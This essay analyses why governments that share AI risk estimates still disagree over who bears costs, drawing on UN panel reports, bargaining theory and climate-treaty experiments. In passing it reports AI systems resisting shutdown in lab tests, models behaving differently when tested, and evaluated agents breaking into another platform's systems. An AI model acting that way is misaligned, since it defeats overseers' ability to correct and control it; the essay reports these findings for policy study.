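# Who gains and who pays: distributional disputes over AI that shared risk assessments do not settle

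## What makes a dispute over AI distributional rather than scientific?

A dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) is distributional if the parties disagree about who receives the benefits or bears the burdens of an arrangement, and would still disagree if they held the same factual beliefs. Governments have discussed AI's dangers at international meetings since a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Much of what they argue about sounds scientific, such as how dangerous the technology is, how soon it will be dangerous, and how anyone would find out, but part of the argument would continue even if scientists had answered those questions.

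Suppose two governments agree that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and that a five-year pause in building stronger models would lower the chance to 3 percent. (The figures are invented.) One governs a rich country whose hospitals, banks and ministries already use the best models on the market. It wants a pause, which would leave those systems running. The other governs a poor country with few doctors and hardly any AI in its clinics. It wants access first, because a pause that began today would hold the country at its current level of access. The governments disagree because a pause would affect their countries differently, not because either has misjudged the risk.

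Suppose a rich country and a poor country agree that a pause in AI development would cut the probability of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units to its own people. The reduced risk is then worth 20 units to each. If the rich country loses 5 units from delayed progress and the poor country loses 25, the pause leaves the rich country 15 units better off and the poor country 5 worse off. Bringing their risk estimates closer together cannot help, since the estimates already match. A transfer of 10 units from the rich country to the poor one, in money or in access to models, would leave each 5 units better off. The poor country would also sign without a transfer if both governments came to believe, based on new research, that a pause cut the risk by three points, because the reduced risk would then be worth 30 units to each.

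In these disputes, compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, most of them in the United States and China. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off. The Global South is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whose positions differ a great deal. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called India "kind of privileged" within the group because of its size and pool of talent, according to the UN transcript of a July 2026 briefing.

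The same facts about open-weight models can support opposite demands. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that a country running such a model can keep sensitive data at home, and that the producer cannot revoke access, monitor use, or intervene when somebody removes the safeguards. A health ministry that fears losing its supplier may want the model precisely because the producer has no control over it. An agency that guards a power grid may see that lack of control as the danger, and the two could agree on every fact.

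### Four kinds of disagreement

The simplest disagreements, and there are many, are about facts, such as what models can do, how likely a harm is, and what a measure would achieve. The UN panel's members list questions they could not answer confidently, including how much AI helps non-state groups deliberately cause a pandemic. The economic forecasts they collected range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold. Governments that plan around opposite ends of that range will want different policies, and better evidence could lead them to agree.

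Governments can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, as Linford (2026), in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, reported. Someone could share every one of Altman's probabilities and still answer no. (Altman's company also sells the access, so the preference comes with a stake attached.)

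The two invented governments also disagreed about who gains and who pays. The UN panel's members treat this question as open in the real world too. "Distribution is the unresolved core question," they write in their chapter on the economy, referring to distribution between workers and owners of capital, between firms, and between countries.

Finally, governments can disagree about whether others will comply. A pause is worth less to a government that expects a rival to keep training models in secret. In the arithmetic above, an even chance that somebody cheats and undoes the benefit would cut the value of the pause from 20 units to 10.

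To separate most of these cases, it is enough to ask whether the dispute would survive if every party held the same probabilities. Disputes about facts would end, and so would most disputes about compliance, because the expectation that a rival will cheat is itself a probability. The parties may still dispute who suffers most if the rival does cheat, which is a distributional question. Disputes about acceptable risk would also survive, but they are not always distributional. For those, it helps to ask whether a different division of the gains and losses would end the dispute. The poor government in the example would sign for 10 units, while a government that refuses on principle to gamble with its citizens' lives would not sign for any sum.

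Real disputes mix scientific and distributional disagreement, and a government may have reason to present one as the other. A diplomat probably finds it easier to profess doubt about the science than to admit that the country wants a larger share of the gains. A government's conduct after the facts are no longer in question is therefore stronger evidence than its stated reasons.

### The two assessments closest to being shared

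Nobody has yet produced an assessment of AI that all the negotiating governments accept, harms and probabilities included. Two come closest.

The older is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it as an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs the project, more than 30 people write the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, supply the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. The printed list includes China, India, Kenya, Brazil and the European Union, but not the United States.

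Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. They report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Bengio and colleagues say that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

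The 2025 and 2026 editions make no specific policy recommendations. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI and leaves the wider concerns to other bodies.

In forewords by their ministers, two governments introduced the same findings with different priorities. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote about building a secure future through international cooperation. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote under the title "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and asked for responsible openness of models and fair access to compute and data. This is thin evidence of a dispute, because forewords are written as a courtesy and each minister also touches on the other's theme.

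The UN panel has a wider subject and a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its founding resolution, provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country; they are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs as needed. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it will supply no common evidence on the matters that may be most important to rival powers.

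Its members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026. On risk, it reaches much the same conclusions as the safety report. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals on their own) will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The report warns that the gap between what AI can do and what risk management can handle "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that the risks fall unevenly across countries, while most AI development, and the wealth it creates, is concentrated in a few firms and countries.

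In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the brief, three conditions that researchers had long warned of came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

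The two assessments agree on a good deal, including what both call the evidence dilemma: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because Bengio leads one body and co-leads the other, two members of the UN panel were also senior advisers on the safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Ressa called the panel's findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to settle on what all of them could broadly support. The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" also gives no probability. One government could read it as one chance in ten and another as one in ten thousand, and both could endorse it, so real governments are further apart on the facts than the two in the example.

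### The hope behind an IPCC-style panel

The UN panel is modelled on climate science and is the nearest thing AI has to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standing body that assesses research for governments without prescribing policy. Its supporters hope that common evidence will produce common policy. In the launch statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to "use this shared evidence to act together". Ressa hoped governments could agree because the panel's 40 scientists, strangers from every region, had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions.

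The case for an independent assessment body is sound. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. These governments have to negotiate using facts that others supply, which they may reasonably distrust. An independent assessment reduces that distrust and makes it harder to present an unwillingness to pay as doubt about the science.

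Ressa's step from scientists to governments needs testing. The 40 experts had to agree on what the evidence showed, but none of them had to give up a data centre, a market or a year of growth to do so. Bengio drew a similar line at the July briefing, between truth and "preferences". "When they mix, the truth gets distorted," he said, pointing to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The co-chairs therefore made no policy recommendations, even when reporters pressed them on whether an international body should examine new models before release. They left such choices to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of all member states. It meets for at most two days a year. Participants at a July meeting said its present mandate covers only one more session, according to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,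 2026).

The same participants saw views on AI's risks converging, partly because of the two assessments, but priorities had not converged as much. In the consultations before the first Dialogue, only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This evidence is only suggestive, because the consultations took place before the panel reported and the ranking compares governments with companies and civil society. The harder question is how governments differ from one another.

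The UN's AI panel resembles the IPCC but gives governments less control. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Each cycle takes six to seven years, but it ends with summaries that governments have endorsed. The AI panel reports every year without needing any government's approval, so its reports represent the consensus of 40 individuals, not of governments. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a light channel for governments to guide the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any government influence. They were arguing over who would have a say in the panel's work, which no finding about AI could have settled.

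Some critics doubt that the science and the politics can be separated so cleanly. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies built on it will leave them out too. If Salvaggio is right, a seemingly technical choice of wording could affect who pays for harm.

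Not every government accepts these assessments, or even the body that produced one of them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and spoke of technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel had not yet published anything, so the American objection concerned sovereignty and rivalry rather than any estimate of risk. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told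 the Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. Governments that welcomed the panel also wanted different things from it. The United Kingdom's representative emphasised independence and rigour, while China's urged the members to make capacity-building a "core issue". The panel published a brief on capacity-building in November.

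## Why can states that share a risk estimate still fail to agree?

In the pause example, the rich country could win the poor one over with a transfer of 10 units, but a transfer of 6 or 14 would also leave both better off than no pause. With 6, the rich country has a net gain of 9 and the poor one a net gain of 1; with 14, the gains are reversed. Two governments that both want a pause could argue about the size of the transfer for years, with no pause in the meantime. Political scientists worked out much of the theory of such failures in the 1980s and 1990s, with trade, arms control and telecommunications in mind.

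In a second invented example, state A has frontier AI and state B does not. Both believe that restraint, meaning any agreed limit on building, releasing or exporting AI, would spare each of them an expected loss of 8 units. Restraint costs 11 units in total, from sources such as delayed products and idle data centres, and each possible pact splits this cost differently. Pact 1 puts 2 units on A and 9 on B, pact 2 puts 4 on A and 7 on B, and pact 3 puts 7 on A and 4 on B.

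B rejects pact 1 without disputing any fact, because it would have to give up 9 units to avoid losing 8. Both states would be better off with either pact 2 or pact 3 than with no pact, but A would gain 4 units from pact 2 and only 1 from pact 3, while B would gain 1 from pact 2 and 4 from pact 3. They may fail to agree on which of the two to adopt, and so lose the 5 units that either would bring them in total.

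### Many agreements that beat none

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, follows the game theorists John Nash and Thomas Schelling in defining a bargaining problem as a situation where there are several agreements that all the parties would keep and would prefer to no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. He argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with such a problem, because there is nearly always more than one way to write the treaty.

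Economists picture the possible agreements as points on a line, the Pareto frontier. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as the line where one player cannot do better without making the other worse off. All three pacts lie on it because each divides the same 5 units. The outcome without a pact lies inside the frontier, where both states could still gain.

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes on that frontier. Most theorists of the time blamed failed cooperation on something like market failure. They thought states were stuck with an outcome that was bad for all of them because they lacked information or could not catch cheats, and that a well-designed institution could free them. Krasner looked at broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing other countries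 from satellites), and found states arguing about which point on the frontier to choose. In broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, no international regime developed and the stronger states had "simply done what they pleased". Where no state could impose its choice, as with the radio spectrum, states made rules and then changed them as new technology shifted power.

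Krasner concluded that relative power explained these arrangements better than knowledge did. His finding comes from one sector, communications, where hardly anyone disputed the physics of radio interference. The case is therefore useful for studying how states fight over shares, but it is a poor basis for comparing the effects of those fights with the effects of scientific doubt, which is much greater in AI.

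### Changing only the estimate

A and B can substitute for the missing comparison. The table shows what each would gain or lose if the shared estimate changed but the costs did not, with A's figure first.

| Pact | Cost to A / B | Loss avoided: 4 each | Loss avoided: 8 each | Loss avoided: 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 9 | +2 / −5 | +6 / −1 | +10 / +3 |
| 2 | 4 / 7 | 0 / −3 | +4 / +1 | +8 / +5 |
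| 3 | 7 / 4 | −3 / 0 | +1 / +4 | +5 / +8 |

If restraint avoids only 4 units of loss for each state, it saves 8 units in total and costs 11. Some split of the cost might benefit one state, but none can benefit both, so the governments are right not to sign. If restraint avoids 12 units for each state, B would accept even pact 1 over no pact, but would still prefer pact 3. The larger benefit makes more pacts acceptable to the states but does not determine which one they choose.

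A state gains from a pact only if its share of the cost is less than *L*, the loss that each state avoids. The two shares add up to 11, so no split works for both states unless *L* is more than 5.5. Above 11, every split works. Between 5.5 and 11, whether a pact works depends on how the cost is split. With *L* at 8, for example, A's share has to lie between 3 and 8 units. Pact 1 fails because A's share is only 2, which leaves B with 9, more than the loss it avoids.

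An obstacle is binding if removing it would make agreement possible with everything else unchanged. When *L* is 8 and pact 1 is the only draft on the table, distribution is binding, because moving 2 units of cost from B to A turns pact 1 into pact 2. A could get the same result with a side payment, which is money, access or some other concession that leaves a party better off for signing, provided that B trusted A to deliver it. New research that raised *L* above 9 would also win B over. But two governments whose estimate of 8 is correct have nothing more to learn, and then only a different division will help. (Whether learning tends to help or hinder agreement is a question on which models differ.)

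### Why holding out can pay

Pacts 2 and 3 both pass the test, yet states may still sign neither. In the 1980s, theorists treated most treaties as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can keep such a bargain going by threatening to retaliate against cheating. Theorists called this expectation the "shadow of the future" and thought that a longer shadow made cooperation more likely.

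Fearon pointed out that states have to choose a bargain before they can keep it, and put the two steps into one model. Two states each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives in. They then have to keep that deal, although either could profit for a while by cheating before the other noticed. Let a deal be worth *z* a year to a state, let undetected cheating be worth *a*, and let a breakdown of cooperation cost it *c*. The state will keep its word if

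*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future and Δ is the time it takes to detect a violation. Patience and quick detection both help. Lopsided deals are harder to sustain between equals, because the state with the smaller *z* has more reason to cheat.

Patience has the opposite effect on the choice of a deal. Suppose the units in the example are yearly amounts and both states discount the future at 10 percent a year. By waiting another year, A loses the 1 unit that pact 3 would have brought it. If B gives in, A gets pact 2 instead, which is 3 units a year better and so worth 30 units today. A therefore breaks even by waiting if the chance of B giving in that year is about one in thirty, and the same is true for B. In Fearon's equilibrium, each side gives in at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. For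 A and B, a dispute that does not end at once then lasts 15 years on average. If they are more patient and discount the future at 2 percent, the average is 75 years.

These two states have a lot to fight over, since the better pact gives four times the gain of the worse one. In Fearon's own illustration, the better deal is only 20 percent better than the worse one, and states that discount at 10 percent agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. Uncertainty also gives states a reason to wait. A government that would suffer little without a deal can hold out longer, so holding out is a way to convince the other side that it must offer good terms.

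The weak point is the assumption that only two deals are possible. A and B could split the difference, pay 5.5 units each and gain 2.5 each. In standard models where the parties know each other's valuations and can make any offer, they usually agree at once. When they have private information, the results differ across models. As the parties lose less by waiting, some models produce immediate agreement and others endless delay. Fearon therefore expects damaging standoffs in only some of the cases where the future matters a great deal.

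The early Cold War may have been a case of states delaying an agreement to hold out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". The arms race was expensive, but Dulles expected Moscow to give way first and did not want to give up American bargaining power for too little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most US officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could imagine getting, in which case there was no bargain to delay. Fearon calls the evidence preliminary, partly because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future.

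The argument suggests that governments will fight hardest over AI rules they expect to last. A pact that expired after two years would give them less to gain by holding out for better terms, but also less to lose by cheating, particularly towards the end.

### The same estimate, different stakes

So far, A and B have differed almost only in the costs they bear. Real governments that agreed on every probability would still differ in other ways, and each difference changes which pacts they would sign.

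A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. Suppose A could protect its own power grids and laboratories without B's help and gain 3 units. A would then reject pact 3, which is worth 1 unit to it, but would still accept pact 2. Fearon treats this as the meaning of power in a negotiation: the state that loses less without a deal can insist on better terms, and a weaker state will accept a lopsided treaty because its alternative is worse.

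Exposure to harm can work the same way, with the unpleasant result that the country AI would hurt more is willing to give up more for restraint. Suppose both states agree on the probability of a disaster, but B has weaker hospitals and older computer systems, so restraint spares B 10 units of loss and A only 6. The total is still 16. Pact 1 now gives B a gain of 1, so B will sign it if it can get nothing better, while A will refuse pact 3.

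Time horizons matter because a pact has its costs now and its benefits later. If the disaster is ten years away, a loss of 8 units is worth about 6.6 today to a government that discounts at 2 percent a year, but only 3.1 to one that discounts at 10 percent, perhaps because it faces a debt crisis or an election. If A is the patient one and B the impatient one, restraint is worth 9.7 units to them together and costs 11. No division of the upfront cost satisfies both, although they share the forecast. (A could pay most of B's share now and collect later, if it believed that B would pay.)

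Governments also differ in their willingness to take risks. An expected loss of 8 units could mean a certain loss of 8, or one chance in a hundred of losing 800. A cautious government might give up 10 units to avoid the second, so it would accept a certain loss of 9. Caution may depend on where a country thinks it stands. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, remarks that states are generally careful with gains and readier to gamble when they face losses. A government that sees its country falling behind might therefore prefer the risks of unrestrained AI to a safe decline.

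### When the other side's gain is the problem

All of this assumes that A and B care only about their own gains. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued in 1988 that states must also consider their partners' gains, because no authority stands above them and a partner that gains more now may be a stronger opponent later. He therefore expected states to care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, and to turn down arrangements that would bring them large gains if their partners would gain more.

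Lieshout reproduces Grieco's formula for this. The value of an agreement to a state is its own gain minus *k* times the gap (its partner's gain minus its own), where *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. Under pact 3, A gains 1 unit and B gains 4, so the pact is worth 1 − 3*k* to A. If *k* is more than one third, A refuses pact 3 and B refuses pact 2 for the same reason, although each pact would make both states better off. An even split, with a gain of 2.5 each, leaves no gap, so both states accept it at any value of *k*.

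Lieshout objected that Grieco had left out what happens without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that stands to gain more from the alliance, however much it resents the difference. Without a pact, A may race ahead of B, so B's concern for its relative position can be a reason to sign.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains can impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect shrinks as more states take part, since a country that stays out because one partner would gain too much may fall behind everyone who signs. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and under different ones relative gains can still impede cooperation in larger groups. Snidal also allowed that a few central powers might still shape who cooperates with whom. AI looks closer to that case than to one with many equal states,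 because most of its compute is in the United States and China.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) objected that both camps assumed different preferences and then derived different behaviour from them. Powell built a model in which a state's concern for relative gains changes with the constraints it faces. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), by a political scientist who teaches the debate, explains that this concern is therefore an effect of the security environment, such as how much attackers have the advantage over defenders, and that scholars had mistaken it for a cause. In Grieco's formula, *k* would then need explaining. It could be near zero between two friendly countries and high between two rivals negotiating the same pact.

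Fearon describes the fear of relative gains as a problem of promises. State B would not mind state A growing stronger if A could bind itself never to use the extra strength against B. The threat of retaliation may not help, because by the time A breaks its word, B may be too weak to retaliate. But this fear blocks a deal only if the two states cannot find a division of the gains that preserves the balance of power. Fearon credits Snidal with noticing that nobody had explained when that would be impossible. Studies of American, European and Japanese trade talks also provided little evidence of this fear. Governments bargained hard for advantage but showed few signs of worrying about later threats or extortion.

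Rivals more plausibly fear each other's gains from frontier AI than from tariffs, because armies can use the same models as hospitals. If they do, compensation may not work. Chips and model access would satisfy a poor country that wants better clinics, but they would alarm a rival that worries about how that country will use them.

### What the example takes for granted

This example assumes that neither A nor B expects the other to cheat. An even chance of cheating would halve the value of the pause, as in the earlier example, and cut the loss each state avoids from 8 units to 4. No division of the cost would then get both states to agree. The binding obstacle would be verification rather than distribution.

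States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring instead, sign something vague, or not talk at all. Arms control followed roughly this course. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its soil, and there was little serious bargaining. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance. After satellites made it possible to count missiles, the two sides argued mainly about how many each could have.

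The record of negotiations is misleading because it leaves out cases in which verification was so hopeless that nobody sat down to negotiate. Diplomats who argue about shares have probably already decided that compliance can be checked, so distribution will look like the main obstacle in the talks that did take place. Enforcement can also fail after the bargaining is over. Drezner tested the two explanations on multilateral economic sanctions in the journal *International Organization* in 2000. He found that enforcement problems undermined the sanctions, rather than bargaining problems, as private firms evaded them and governments backslid.

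B's refusal matters only if the pact cannot work without B. When many states negotiate, those that hold out risk being excluded, and Fearon expects this risk to restrain any state that the others can do without. When talks with Britain on the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened exclusion by raising the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. A country with no advanced chips and no AI developers could have a sound complaint about who bears the burden of a limit on training and still be unable to block the limit. It would have more leverage over an agreement that depended on its data centres, its minerals or its refusal to host developers evading the rules elsewhere.

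The example also treats each state as a single actor. Pact 2 gives A a net gain of 4 units, but the 4 units of cost might fall on a few AI and chip companies that know exactly what they would lose, while the 8 units of benefit are spread across a population that will never know which disaster it escaped. The companies therefore have a stronger reason to lobby. If they block the pact, the cause is a distributional dispute within A, which better terms between A and B would not resolve.

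Domestic politics can slow bargaining. Fearon notes that every new offer may need the consent of ministries and interest groups, which helps explain why governments defend two fixed positions when they could compromise between them. Occasionally, domestic politics speeds bargaining up. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times, each waiting for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

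## Does better science make agreement easier or harder?

New research helped the invented states A and B agree when it raised the loss that both expected to avoid. But scientists may also find that one country has far more to fear than another, and a government that learns it is fairly safe may no longer want to make sacrifices for restraint. Economists have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly in relation to climate treaties, and some have tested their models on students playing for real money.

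### The veil of uncertainty

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on rules more easily when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them personally. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", someone who may end up on either side of a rule has reason to want a fair one. In 1994, the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements. Suppose two governments want a rule on who pays when an AI agent damages a foreign bank. If neither knows which country will have the developers and which the banks, both can support a moderate rule. Once they know, the country with the banks will want strict liability and the country with the developers will want hardly any.

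The economist Richard Cooper disagreed. He studied a century of public health agreements and concluded in 1989 that countries are unlikely to cooperate while cooperation costs something and its benefits remain uncertain.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modeled the veil with three countries that can cut their emissions at the same cost but will benefit unequally from the cuts. All three sign an agreement if they negotiate before anyone knows who will benefit most, but at most two sign if they negotiate afterwards. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information may well have a negative social value.

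The payoff formula that Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, use for the same problem makes it possible to follow this in numbers. A country's payoff is *b* × *Y* − *y*²/2, where *Y* is the total cut by all three countries, *y* is the country's own cut, and *b* is its benefit from each unit. The values of *b* are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country has which, so each expects 2. Signatories choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, which means 6 units each, and each expects a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, because the other two would then cut less. (The model assumes that an indifferent country signs, so the full treaty only just holds.)

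Then scientists find out which country is which.

| | Country 1 (*b* = 1) | Country 2 (*b* = 2) | Country 3 (*b* = 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| This country stays out, the other two sign | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | – |
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

Country 1 now sees that the treaty would bring it nothing, and drops out. The other two cannot keep a smaller treaty going, because country 2 would get 9.5 from it and 10 with no treaty. The total payoff falls from 54 to 29. The treaty collapses because of the new findings, even though all three governments accept them.

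Country 3 could still save the treaty by paying country 1 between 10.5 and 13.5 units. Each country has to get at least as much from the treaty as it would by staying out. Those minimum amounts add up to 51 and the treaty produces 54, so a payment in that range would be enough to keep everyone in. Learning undermined the treaty here only because the countries made no payments to each other.

The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph added an intermediate case, in which governments decide whether to join before they learn the facts and how much to do afterward. A framework treaty that countries join first and fill with targets later would work roughly like this. Their models, too, suggested that learning tends to hurt.

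Finus and Pintassilgo tested this result with different numbers of countries and different kinds of uncertainty. With four or more countries and no transfers, three countries sign if they do not yet know who benefits most, and only two sign if they do. With partial learning, three still sign, but the total payoff is lower than if they had learned nothing. When the uncertainty is instead about the overall size of the benefit, and every country is affected alike, learning the true size always raises the total payoff because countries stop doing too much or too little. The number of signatories stays at three.

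Without transfers, learning which countries have high costs again reduces the number of signatories from three to two, but it also lets each country match its effort to its costs. That benefit outweighs the loss of a signatory when there are eight or more countries. With transfers, learning about costs is always better than ignorance.

Transfers can even make differences between countries useful. In the model with unequal benefits, full knowledge combined with transfers produces larger treaties than ignorance when there are nine or more countries, and a higher total payoff when there are ten or more. Without a treaty, countries that benefit a lot would make expensive cuts at home while others made hardly any. A treaty lets its members distribute the cuts more cheaply. The more the members differ, the more they save, and they can use the savings to pay the reluctant ones.

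Other models mostly support this. Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that with side payments, it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after learning. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) used a richer climate model with transfers between world regions and reached much more positive conclusions about learning. In *The role of uncertainty and learning* (2013), the journal version of their work, Finus and Pintassilgo call it ironic that governments often use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

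In most of these models, only two or three countries sign the treaty, however many there are in the world, because nothing punishes a country for staying out.

### Where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a different kind of ignorance. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, plus €20 that they could lose but not spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost about €15. Players could announce a group target and a personal pledge beforehand, but neither was binding.

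The threshold was exactly 150 chips in some groups, while in others a computerised wheel picked a number between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. The loss was also either fixed at €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then reported on 500 students and several narrower ranges.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that gave enough to rule out the loss |
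|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 |

(The 2014 results for 150 and for 100–200 match the 2012 ones exactly, so they may come from the same sessions.)

This happens because a single chip can matter much more when the threshold is known. If the threshold is 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a player who keeps back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That chip costs the player €1 but is worth only 20 cents to them, 15 from the lower risk and the 5 that every chip pays. The group would still gain from giving 200 chips, but each player gains from holding back.

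By the same arithmetic, buying the expensive chips makes sense for an individual only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The results fit this limit well. With a range of 10 chips, four groups ruled out the loss and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, none of the ten groups had any chance of avoiding it.

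Talking did not help the groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds. In a 2012 experiment, players who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips proposed a group total of 166 on average, pledged 158 between them and gave 77. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged.

Even an uncertain threshold may help people cooperate. According to a review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face one than when they face only gradual damage.

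### The same facts and unequal wealth

Barrett and Dannenberg's players all started with the same money and faced the same loss, so an equal division was the obvious one. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied something closer to a distributional dispute in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. Their 240 students played in groups of six. Everyone knew the threshold, the probability of disaster and how much money a disaster would cost, but in half of the groups some players were richer than others.

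Each player started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the players kept what they had left. If it did not, they had a 50 percent chance of losing everything. The computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the three "poor" players with €28 and the three "rich" ones with €40.

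Equal payments from then on would have left a rich player with €26 and a poor one with €14. But a poor player could also expect €14 if nobody paid any more and the group accepted the risk. The poor therefore had nothing to gain from equal payments, and the rich had to pay more.

Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. When players could make non-binding announcements of their intentions twice during the game, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players had usually moved first. They paid an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they could choose their contribution, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. After the game, 90 percent of the poor players and 62 percent of the rich players said the rich should pay more.

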